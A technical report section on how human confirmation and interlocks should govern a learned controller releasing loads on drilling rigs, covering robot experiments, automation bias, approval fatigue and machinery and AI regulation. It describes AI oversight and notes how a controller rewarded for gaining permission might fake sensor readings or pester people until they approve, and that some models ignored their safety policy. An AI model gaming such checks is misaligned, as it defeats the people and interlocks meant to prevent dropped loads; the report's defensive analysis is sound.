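On a floating rig, waves can take the weight off the elevator for a moment and then put it back, so the one-second wait in the worked example might be far too short. Engineers would have to find the right value by recording hoist loads on the rig in rough weather.

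### Experiments that control a gripper's release

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the request-and-permit design. It lets general-purpose AI models control robot arms, but only under permissions, called leases, that each cover one task, action or operation. A "commit gate" pauses the robot before it opens its gripper or pours something, because a release approved at the start of a long movement may be unsafe by the end. The written safety policy includes the rule that "A previous successful grasp or route approval is not approval to release now."

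The tests included putting a phone into water, carrying a drink over a laptop and lowering an object into a basket that a cat had just jumped into. The researchers counted near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as harm.

| AI model controlling the arm | Harm in simulation, without and with LEASH | Harm on the physical robot, without and with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 15.4% → 0% |
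| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 38.5% → 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 23.1% → 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 15.4% → 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 76.9% → 38.5% |

Each simulation figure comes from 276 runs and each physical one from 13. Even with no harm in 13 runs, the true rate of harm could be as high as one in five, at 95% confidence. LEASH also gives the safety policy to the model controlling the arm, so the gates may not account for all of the improvement. For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in simulation, LEASH made the average run less than 2% longer.

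LEASH's gates use a learned model called Jev, which scores the safety of each proposal from 0 to 1 based on camera images. A task or movement needs a score above 0.5, but opening the gripper needs only 0.3. A pipe elevator should instead apply its strictest test to the release, and should use load and grip sensors instead of a score.

Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Better Curriculum*, used a conventional controller with touch sensors to hold a plastic cup weighing 3.5 grams. A learned controller moved the arm and sent an "open" signal, but the conventional controller released the cup only if that signal persisted. While the robot was placing the cup, a second person pushed sideways with a stick. The robot kept hold of the cup in 11 of 20 trials with the learned controller alone, and in all 20 when the conventional controller operated the gripper. The trials did not test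 whether the gripper could prevent a badly timed release, but they still support giving a separate controller authority over it.

A learned controller can also fail to release an object. *VREgo* (2026) trained robots on demonstrations that people recorded with virtual-reality headsets. The controller repeatedly planned 50 steps ahead but carried out only the first part of each plan. In 144 of 155 plans made with the gripper closed, the release came at step 48, beyond the part it carried out, so the robot kept postponing the release. The people in the demonstrations had paused for about a second after putting an object down, and a controller that receives only current observations cannot tell how long a pause has lasted.

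On a rig, this fault would leave the pipe safely held, but it shows that a planned release is not a request to open now. The learned controller should request the release in a separate message when it is due.

An "open" command does not prove that the load has come free. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) includes this warning in its instructions for robot agents, which also require the agent to check that something supports the whole object before letting go. A rig's safety controller should enforce both the support check and a check that the load has come free, because a model can ignore its instructions, as Gemini 4 Argon sometimes did with LEASH's safety policy. After each release, the hoist should stay still until a sensor confirms that the jaws are fully open.

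Learned controllers have also begun to handle heavier loads. *Learning Grasp Targeting from Point Clouds for Log Pile Clearing* (2026) reports 12 trials on a hydraulic crane. Two learned controllers emptied a flat rack of logs, while a simple geometric rule cleared 62% of it. On another pile, the rule cleared everything. *Predict the Swing, Match the Speed* (2026) applies learning to pipe stabbing, in which a robot guides a hanging pipe into the one below, but all its results come from simulation.

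None of these experiments required two people to consent to a physical release. They support separating the request from the permission, but the evidence for requiring two consents comes from drilling accidents and studies of people checking each other's work.

### One wrong signal reaching every check

Suppose a learned camera system reports that a joint has landed in the spider when it is still hanging just above. The learned controller uses that report to make its request. If the safety controller also uses it to set M, and both people see "landed" on their screens, then all four inputs to the formula depend on the camera system, and a single error can set them all to 1.

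Another copy of the camera system would not help much, because shared faults are common in learned systems, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) applies ISO 13849-1 to a robot safety system with two processors. A second processor can guard against the first breaking down, but not against both receiving the same false picture.

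Nesti and colleagues kept the trusted part of their wheeled rover's control system mostly separate from the neural network. The trusted part ran in its own protected section of the computer, read the laser distance sensor directly and was the only part with direct control of the motors. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, and an operator had to acknowledge the stop before the neural network could drive again. But the neural network steered using distances from the same sensor, so a false reading could have caused errors in both.

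On a rig, the safety controller should set M from a load sensor on the hoist and a sensor that detects how far the slips have moved. Neither needs machine learning. At least one of the two people should look at the slips directly, or through a camera that the learned system does not interpret. Engineers can test the arrangement by feeding a false "landed" report to the learned controller while a joint hangs over an empty floor. The safety controller should receive the release request and keep the elevator shut.

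### Training with or without the interlock

A controller that trains with an interlock may come to depend on it. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers in simulation to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. In one two-dimensional docking test, controllers trained with a safeguard succeeded 92% of the time with it on, but 34% with it off.

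Penalising the controllers whenever the safeguard intervened reduced the gap, to 73% with the safeguard on and 46% with it off. In three-dimensional docking, controllers trained with the penalty did about equally well with the safeguard on or off. Dependence on the safeguard also varied with the random seed used for training, so a developer can't assume that a new version of a controller is free of it because an earlier one was.

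It matters whether the learned controller depends on the interlock, even if the interlock is always there. If training does not penalise early requests, the controller may make many of them, and the interlock becomes the main protection instead of a backup. Suppose the interlock wrongly permits one bad request in 100,000, and leave aside the two people's consents. At 240 releases a shift, a controller that makes a bad request once in 1,000 releases would have one permitted about every 417,000 shifts. If it made a bad request once in ten releases, this would happen about every 4,200 shifts, or roughly every six years on a rig that works two shifts a day.

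Leaving the interlock out of training has drawbacks too. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated agent that had to avoid slipping into lava learned its task reasonably well without a shield, but broke the safety rule throughout training. *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed both the safeguard and the penalty for triggering it from the training of three simulated controllers. All three then had to update their commands more often. One that balanced a pole on a cart went from updating every 0.31 seconds to every 0.17 seconds.

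Feng and colleagues tested on a real robot whether to use a touch-sensing controller during demonstrations or add it after training. They trained one learned controller on demonstrations in which the touch-sensing controller regulated the gripper. It later held a cup properly in 19 of 20 trials without the touch-sensing controller. A learned controller trained on ordinary manual demonstrations held the cup properly in 3 of 20. Adding the touch-sensing controller after training raised this to 10, but the robot still dropped the cup in 6 trials. The demonstrations taught the robot how to hold a cup, so the results are only indirect evidence about learning when to release one.

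The most successful controllers in Hamilton and colleagues' study trained without a safeguard but received a penalty for breaking the safety limits. This is practical in a simulator because a dropped pipe can't hurt anyone. A developer could train the pipe controller this way first, then continue with a simulated interlock and a small penalty for each rejected request. Before installation, the developer should switch the simulated interlock off and count how many joints the controller drops.

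Rewarding the controller for getting permission would be a mistake, because it would give the controller an incentive to get permission even when the pipe isn't properly held. It might learn to produce the right sensor readings, for example by shaking the joint until the slip sensor signals a grip, or to repeat its request until someone gives in. None of the experiments described here tested for this on a clamp.

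A better reward would depend on where the joint ends up, measured by a sensor that the safety controller does not use. Any penalty for rejected requests has to be small, because the learned controller can avoid it by finding bad requests that the interlock misses. Two rejections for the same joint could also end the learned controller's attempt and hand the job to the driller.

### Replacing the second person with a machine

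A company might want another AI model to give the second consent. It would not get bored after 240 releases, and it could watch several cameras at once. It could also be fast and cheap. Zhu and colleagues chose Jev partly for its speed, since a general-purpose model had taken about 20 seconds per decision. Their three gates together cost about half a US cent per run.

The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look, because the models controlling the arm rarely proposed anything unsafe. When GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol controlled it in simulation, the researchers could check hundreds or thousands of approvals at each action or commit gate, and no more than two at any gate were unsafe. If a learned controller makes one bad request in 1,000, a confirmer that approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time.

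The share of bad requests that the confirmer refuses is the more useful figure. The researchers tested LEASH's first gate, which decides whether a whole task is acceptable, on tasks whose right answers they already knew. Jev blocked only about half of the unsafe tasks in simulation, and an alternative from OpenAI blocked 4 of 87. When the weaker GPT-6 Luna controlled the arm, at least 25 unsafe actions passed the gate that checks individual movements. A company should therefore test a confirmer on a large set of deliberately bad requests, including requests to release a load when its joint looks landed but isn't.

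A second model trained on similar data may make the same mistakes as the first. For example, both may treat a crew member stepping back as a sign that the pipe is secure. Adding more models does not necessarily solve this. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes collective approval before an AI agent's changes to cloud computing systems take effect. Its gate can enforce the approval procedure, but the judgements behind the approvals remain probabilistic.

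Approval by one person and one model is not dual authorisation. The model could have a veto instead, which adds a term to the condition:

O = R · M · D · P · V

V is 1 unless the model vetoes the release. If the rest of the system stays the same, the veto can only prevent releases, so its mistakes cause delays rather than dropped pipe. The two people authorising the release should decide before they see the model's output, or they may just follow it.

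If a rig cannot spare a second person for every release, a better substitute is a sensor that measures something the other sensors don't, such as the racking system's grip on the pipe.

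## How well people check an automated controller's requests

When a learned controller runs the lift, it proposes when to open the elevator, and the driller agrees or refuses. These proposals are nearly always right and arrive about every three minutes, and their wording on the screen affects what the driller looks for.

Remote staff already answer questions from driverless cars. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hitting anyone. The US National Transportation Safety Board has not yet determined the cause, according to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*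 (2026).

The car had stopped correctly before it sent the agent its question. The question combined two facts, so "no" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Asking what the lights and stop arms were doing would have given the agent a reason to look at them.

### Automation bias and vigilance decline

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

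*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. A driller with colleagues on the rig floor has a strong reason to check requests, so results from online workers may overstate the bias among drillers.

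People become worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect called vigilance decline. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that this happens to drivers of automated cars even in realistic conditions, contrary to some critics' view that the decline is a product of artificial laboratory tasks. The effect can be small over short periods. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) had 32 people supervise simulated ships. Watching for 30 minutes instead of five affected boredom but made little difference to performance, though a 12-hour shift is a much harder test.

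People are also worse at spotting things that rarely appear. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes older research on airport X-rays in which people missed more targets when 2% of images contained one than when half did. They also decided faster that nothing was there when targets were rare. Wrong release requests should make up far less than 2% of requests.

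### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. This rate alone doesn't show how carefully users check the commands, because careful users would also approve 97% of them if that share were harmless. The rate may instead reflect approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

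Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they are willing to refuse, though they may reject a plan only because they prefer another way to do the job. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working.

The 97% figure also excludes actions that ran without a prompt. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had allowed actions to run without review.

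To measure how well people check prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. A driller confirming 20 releases an hour would reach 50 prompts in two and a half hours.

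These rates don't transfer directly to a rig. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and each saw only one dangerous command, so the decline was measured across different people. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

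The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them, about 5%. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. This matters for any design that puts a person behind an automatic check. On a rig, the safety controller likewise rejects the obvious mistakes first, so the wrong requests that reach the driller will mostly be those that look right, such as one made while the spider is gripping a different joint.

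### Ten wrong requests in 10,000

Suppose a learned controller makes 10,000 release requests, about three weeks' work on a rig with two shifts a day, and ten of them are wrong. Only the driller's refusal would stop those ten, so if the driller misses half of them, five loads fall.

| Driller | Wrong requests approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every wrong request | 0 | 99.90% |
| Misses half | 5 | 99.95% |
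| Never looks | 10 | 100% |

If drillers never refuse a good request, as assumed in the table, the approval rates of the best and worst drillers differ by a tenth of a percentage point. A manager watching those rates would learn almost nothing about how well each driller checks requests.

Suppose the driller who misses half the bad requests also refuses 1% of good ones. That adds about 100 needless refusals to the five useful ones, or about 20 for each refusal that prevents a drop. A crew that sees so many needless delays may well press the driller to stop refusing.

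If a second person independently missed half of the mistakes too, an average of two or three of the five loads would still fall. If that person saw the first approval and caught only one in ten of the remaining mistakes, four or five would still fall. The one-in-ten figure is a guess. Second inspectors did better in Cymek's experiments, but the second person has little reason to check a first driller whose approvals are right 99.95% of the time.

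### Asking less often

A robot that asks for help selectively can make a supervisor's job easier. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they also checked its object detections. One version of the robot asked for help whenever progress stalled for a fixed time, and another had learned to ask when help was likely to be useful.

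The learned version cut alerts from 17.0 to 10.7 per ten-minute session. The robot explored 14% more ground, and the supervisors reported a lower workload. But the robot's requests were for help with navigation, and the experiment did not test whether people would catch a dangerous request.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well people check an automated assistant's requests. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task.

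| How the assistant got permission | Prompts per person | Share of prompted overreach that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| A person approved every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model allowed some actions and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| People set rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The people who set rules chose "ask" for 81% of those rules, then approved most of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The comparison with other groups is weakened because this group saw only the actions that its own rules sent back, and some of its members joined after random assignment had ended. Still, the results do not suggest that fewer prompts make people more careful.

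A company should remove needless prompts from its rig, such as one for every movement of the empty elevator, because they take up time. It would still need to measure whether checking had improved.

### Asking about the load first

People judge better when they form a view before seeing a wrong suggestion. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found this in two experiments in a legal setting, where judgements were closer to the testimony when people made them before seeing the AI's mistaken assessment. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found a similar benefit among trainee teachers.

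Prompting people to think for themselves before they accept an AI's answer does not fully protect against its errors. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared US military cadets with the general public, people gave their own answer first but still switched to the AI's wrong answer in 9.0% of responses in one sample and 3.9% in the other. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three measures meant to force more careful thought failed to reduce bias in psychiatric risk decisions. People may also resist such measures, since the most effective ones are often the most frustrating (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026).

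On a rig, the driller could be asked what is holding the joint as soon as it lands, before the screen shows that the controller wants to release it. If the question appears only when the sensors detect a grip, "spider" will nearly always be the right answer, and the driller will learn to press it without looking. Asking occasionally during a lift, when the right answer is "elevator", would make pressing "spider" automatically less reliable.

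After the driller answers, the screen should show what the release would do. A request can look harmless on its own but be dangerous because of earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of an agent that asks to send a file to an approved auditor after copying forbidden data into it. They had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

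| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Good requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the results are also consistent with it having no effect. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had far more reason to check them than a driller would.

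The request "Open the elevator" has the same problem as the request to send the file. Opening the elevator is safe when the spider holds the whole string, but not after a worker has unscrewed the stand, as happened on *Thunder Horse*. So the screen should say something like "The stand is unscrewed and only the elevator is keeping it upright."

### Inserting test requests

Airports deal with rare targets by using software to project stored images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of real bags. The results help to identify screeners who miss too many. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require this method, but they caution that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make it less effective.

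On a rig, the company could insert 100 wrong requests among the 10,000, or two or three a shift. If the driller missed half of them, the company would know the miss rate to within about ten percentage points. With ten wrong requests, it would know the rate only to within about 30 points.

The tests would also raise the share of wrong requests from 0.1% to about 1.1%. That might keep drillers more alert, but the X-ray research compared much higher rates. The tests are more certain to help by measuring drillers' performance.

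The elevator should be locked for each test, and the false information should go only to the screen, never to the safety controller. The tests should also imitate mistakes that sensors could miss. A request to drop a joint in mid-air would be too easy to refuse and would make the driller's checking look better than it is.

### Fewer machines and more time

In Veitch and colleagues' ship simulator, people performed worse when supervising three vessels than one, and worse with 20 seconds to act than with 60. In contrast, operators in *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control for automated vehicles, could handle several requests at once, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one. However, they were alert and rested, which a driller near the end of a night shift may not be.

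Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents answer requests from the cars but do not monitor the cars continuously. That ratio can't be copied to a rig, because the number of people needed depends on how often the machines send requests and how long each answer takes.

Suppose one person confirms releases on three rigs, each sending 20 requests an hour, and each check takes 30 seconds. The checks fill half of each hour. If the rigs work independently, about 31% of requests will arrive while the person is busy with another rig, so those requests must wait or the person must hurry. Having one person per rig avoids this and leaves time for the driller's other work. Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues (2025) point out in *CRIOP*, a method for checking control rooms, that drillers' cabins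 already have serious deficiencies in alarm handling. Requests to confirm releases would compete with those alarms for the driller's attention.

A 30-second check uses a sixth of the three minutes available for each joint, so the company has to allow for it in the drilling schedule. The elevator should stay shut while a request is unanswered, however long the driller takes. Refusing should take no more effort than approving, because people corrected fewer mistakes when correcting them took extra work.

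### Whether confirmation only moves the blame

A company can cheaply add a confirmation button, then hold the driller responsible when a load falls. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users now bear almost all the burden of overseeing AI agents but have virtually none of the means to do it well.

The Waymo case shows why the last person to answer is not always the main cause. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that seven driverless-car companies assured the office that their systems would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. Yet the car in Austin acted on the incorrect answer "No". In November, the US road safety regulator began investigating whether an earlier software fix had failed, because most of the school bus incidents under review came after it. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars,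 according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Imperfect checking can still save lives. A driller who catches five of ten wrong requests keeps five loads from falling, and removing the approval button because the driller misses the other five would make the rig more dangerous. But the company should count on the button only for the share of mistakes that drillers catch in realistic tests. If they catch 14%, sensors and interlocks have to stop the other 86%.

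The company should also record what the screen showed, how long the driller had to decide and how many requests came before, so an investigator can judge whether the driller had a fair chance to catch the mistake.

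## What machinery and AI rules require

The main European, Norwegian and British rules on machinery do not require two people to consent before a learned controller releases a load. They mostly set results, such as that a load must not fall unexpectedly, and leave the manufacturer or employer to decide how to achieve them. The European Union also has rules specifically for machines that learn, but these do not apply until 2027 or later.

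### European rules and their dates

In December 2026, machinery sold in the European Union must still comply with the Machinery Directive of 2006, which has no specific requirements for machine learning. The Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027. Products that manufacturers placed on the market under the Directive before then can stay on sale.

A company that adds a learned controller to an older machine after that date may also have to comply with the new Regulation. A change counts as a substantial modification if the original manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and dealing with that risk requires, for example, new protective devices that alter the existing safety controls. Fitting a learned controller and a release interlock to an old elevator could well qualify, and the company would then take on a manufacturer's duties.

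The 2024 AI Act covers AI in all industries. It requires human oversight, risk management and record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk, and it would have applied those requirements directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this to avoid overlap with the Machinery Regulation. Only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply to high-risk AI in machinery, including those on classifying it and testing it in real conditions. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

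| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus takes machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk requirements start to apply to listed uses, such as remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the Commission's new AI requirements for machinery to apply |

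KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the proposal to move machinery came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect on safety will depend on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on technical standards recognised under the AI Act, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

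### Controllers that learn

The Machinery Regulation has extra rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" but doesn't define the term. Cristal Standards (2025) describes considerable debate about the term's meaning and suggests it covers more than many technologists would assume. On a narrow reading, it covers only controllers that keep learning after installation. The Regulation's requirement to assess hazards from a machine's "intended evolution" supports that reading. A broader reading would also include a controller that learned its behaviour in training and no longer changes. The manufacturer of such a controller would be wise to assume the broader reading until an authority settles the question.

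The control system must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". How much this helps prevent an early release depends on how the manufacturer defines the elevator's task. An early release may still fall within "handling pipe", but it clearly falls outside "opening when the spider holds this joint".

Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. For example, a controller must not learn to save time by raising the hoist reading at which the elevator may open. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

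Safety software must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the company must keep the data for a year. A log of interventions and safety software versions must go back five years. These records are only for showing an authority that the machine complies, so a company that wants to learn from its near misses should keep separate records.

Two ergonomics requirements affect how a release request should work. The machine must communicate what it is going to do and why in a way that operators understand, so a screen that shows only "Open elevator?" would probably fall short. Designers must also avoid work at a pace set by the machine and monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. A driller who answers 240 requests a shift, whenever the controller sends them, may be doing both, and requiring a second person to answer them too would put that person in the same position.

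### When an outside body has to check the machine

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, including pipe elevators, which are not on the list of exceptions. But an outside body must assess any self-evolving component that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. If the component is built into a machine, the outside assessment covers only that component. The body can examine a sample of the design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check each unit.

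The division of work between the learned controller and the safety controller is therefore legally important. If a learned camera system decides whether the spider is gripping, it performs a safety function and probably needs outside assessment. If the learned controller only sends requests, and a conventional safety controller uses load and grip sensors to decide whether to allow them, the learned part probably doesn't need outside assessment. The safety controller might need it if a manufacturer sells it separately as a "logic unit", unless the manufacturer follows recognised standards or specifications that cover all the relevant requirements.

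The Omnibus amends the AI Act's definition of a safety component to exclude AI used only for automation or convenience, but AI whose failure would endanger people is included, whatever its manufacturer calls it. Calling a learned controller a productivity feature would therefore not be enough to avoid assessment. A controller that could open the elevator by itself would clearly be a safety component. If a reliable interlock prevented this, a failure would mostly cause delay, and the controller's status would be less certain.

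### Running with a safeguard suspended

Some work is possible only with a guard open or a protective device switched off. For this the Machinery Regulation requires a mode selector that does four things at once:

- disables all other control modes;
- allows hazardous functions only through controls that a person must keep operating;
- allows those functions only in reduced-risk conditions, and prevents hazards from linked sequences;
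- prevents anyone from setting off a hazardous function by acting on the machine's sensors, deliberately or not.

If a design can't meet all four conditions, the selector must activate other measures that make the work area safe.

If a technician switches off the spider's grip interlock to test the elevator, the first condition should disable the learned controller, because automatic operation is another mode. The technician would have to hold a control to open the jaws, and opening them must not make the hoist rise. Since letting go of the control would not stop a falling load, "reduced-risk conditions" should mean an empty elevator. The Regulation requires one person's sustained action here and does not mention a second person.

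The Regulation exempts lifting movements with no risk of collision from its hold-to-run rule and allows them to stop automatically at "pre-selected positions" instead. A learned controller that chooses its own stopping point may not fit this exception, even on an empty rig floor, so its manufacturer may need to give it a fixed list of stopping positions.

### Where the Regulation mentions confirmation

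The Machinery Regulation's closest provision to a confirmation rule covers controls that can perform several different actions. They must display the action clearly and make it "subject to confirmation, where necessary". The *Ocean BlackLion*'s joysticks show why this can be useful, but the rule lets the designer decide whether confirmation is needed and does not require it to come from another person. The European standard for vacuum lifters and magnets is more specific about releases, but its two-action rule also applies to a single operator.

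The Regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to start or change its operating conditions without human intervention, provided this does not lead to a hazardous situation. A learned controller could therefore lawfully release a load without human consent if the manufacturer could show that the interlock made the release safe.

A two-person design must also account for the rule that using one control position must block the others, except for stop controls. The rule is presumably meant to prevent two people from giving conflicting commands. A second consent that can only permit or prevent a release would not create that conflict, but the manufacturer should explain this in the machine's documentation. The simplest approach is to treat one station as the release control and the other as an enabling device.

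The Regulation allows a remote supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless forklift, only to stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position. The supervisor may do this only while able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras. The machine must perform its own safety functions whatever the supervisor orders. A similar rule would have required the Waymo car in Austin to keep waiting because of the stop arms, even after the remote agent's wrong answer.

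### The AI Act's rule for two people

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The Commission has to reflect these requirements in the Machinery Regulation, where they will need some adapting. Nobody can reverse the release of a pipe, so people must exercise oversight before the gripper's jaws open, and stopping the system must leave the jaws shut.

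Article 14(5) requires confirmation by two people, but only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for example by matching a face in a crowd to a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Union or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

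Much of this wording would suit the release of a load, especially "separately" and the requirement for authority, because a second person who copies the first or can't refuse adds little protection. The case for requiring two people is in one way stronger on a rig than in policing, because a crew can't undo dropping a pipe, while police can let a wrongly identified person go.

A load can shift in seconds, whereas the image of a face stays the same while two people study it, so both consents to a release need to be recent. Waiting can also be dangerous if the load is hanging over people or has snagged under a helicopter. A two-person rule for loads would therefore have to specify what happens if the second person doesn't answer.

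Article 14(5) also requires people to verify the system's output, whereas a rig crew has to verify the load. Two people could confirm, without either of them looking at the slips, that the controller had sent a request to open the right elevator.

### How technical standards classify AI

ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that conventional safety functions keep safe, and in the design of safety functions. It notes that established safety standards do not yet address AI and that some forbid it. It also warns that if a system keeps learning, its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested.

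TR 5469 sorts AI by technology class and usage level. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the system needs and methods for achieving them. For Class III, they can't. The usage levels describe the AI's influence on safety:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on a rig |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety-related system | A learned camera system decides whether the spider is gripping |
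| B | Helps engineers develop the safety-related system | An AI model writes part of the interlock's program |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller sends release requests that the interlock must check |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A learned system plans the order of the day's work |

A learned controller that only makes requests fits best at level C, because the interlock has to work each time the controller makes a bad request. Level D would understate its influence. The classification can show how much evidence a design needs, but not how many people should approve a release.

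The certification company Nemko notes that TR 5469 provides guidance, not requirements. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to go further. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as containing requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will give examples, and the comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

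### Norwegian and British rules offshore

The Machinery Regulation excludes ships and mobile offshore units, so other laws apply to many rigs. Norway's Facilities Regulations require petroleum installations to have safety functions that detect abnormal conditions, keep them from becoming accidents and limit the damage if they do. Equipment must be as simple and robust as possible and limit the scope for human error. The regulator's guidelines recommend standards for meeting these requirements, including IEC 61508 for safety functions. Companies may choose other solutions if they can show that these meet the requirements.

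Britain's Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 apply to offshore installations as well as factories. Employers must ensure that control systems are safe, so far as is reasonably practicable, and must allow for the faults expected in use. Starting equipment normally requires a deliberate action on a control, except when the start is part of the normal cycle of an automatic device. The Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998 require employers to position or install lifting equipment so that the risk of a load being "released unintentionally" is as low as reasonably practicable. They also require a competent person to plan each lifting operation.

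The Norwegian rules start from what the installation must be able to do, while the British rules start from what the employer can reasonably be expected to do. Under Norwegian industry guidance, no single error should cause a serious accident. This would count against letting a learned controller open an elevator alone, although an independent interlock could satisfy the guidance without a second person. Cost matters more in Britain. A driller's pedal is cheap, and in a prosecution the employer would have to prove that fitting one was not reasonably practicable. That might be difficult after an accident like the one on the *Deepwater Invictus*, but the employer could still argue that a better sensor made the pedal unnecessary.

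### A fixed rule or a risk assessment

The main argument for a fixed two-person rule is that a risk assessment of a learned controller relies on weak figures. Nobody can list every case in which the controller would send a request to open the elevator, and the company writing the assessment saves money if it concludes that one person is enough. A fixed rule is harder to argue against when a job is running late, and an inspector can check it in minutes. It would also prevent some accidents caused by one person's slip, such as the wrong double-click on the *Ocean BlackLion*.

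An inspector enforcing a dual-authorisation rule would mostly be checking that there are two buttons. Two people looking at the same faulty screen would satisfy the rule, as would a second person who approves every request by the end of a night shift. The rule could also discourage companies from fitting a sensor on the racking system, since they would have to pay for the second person anyway. A single rule would also be unlikely to suit both pipe elevators and helicopter hooks.

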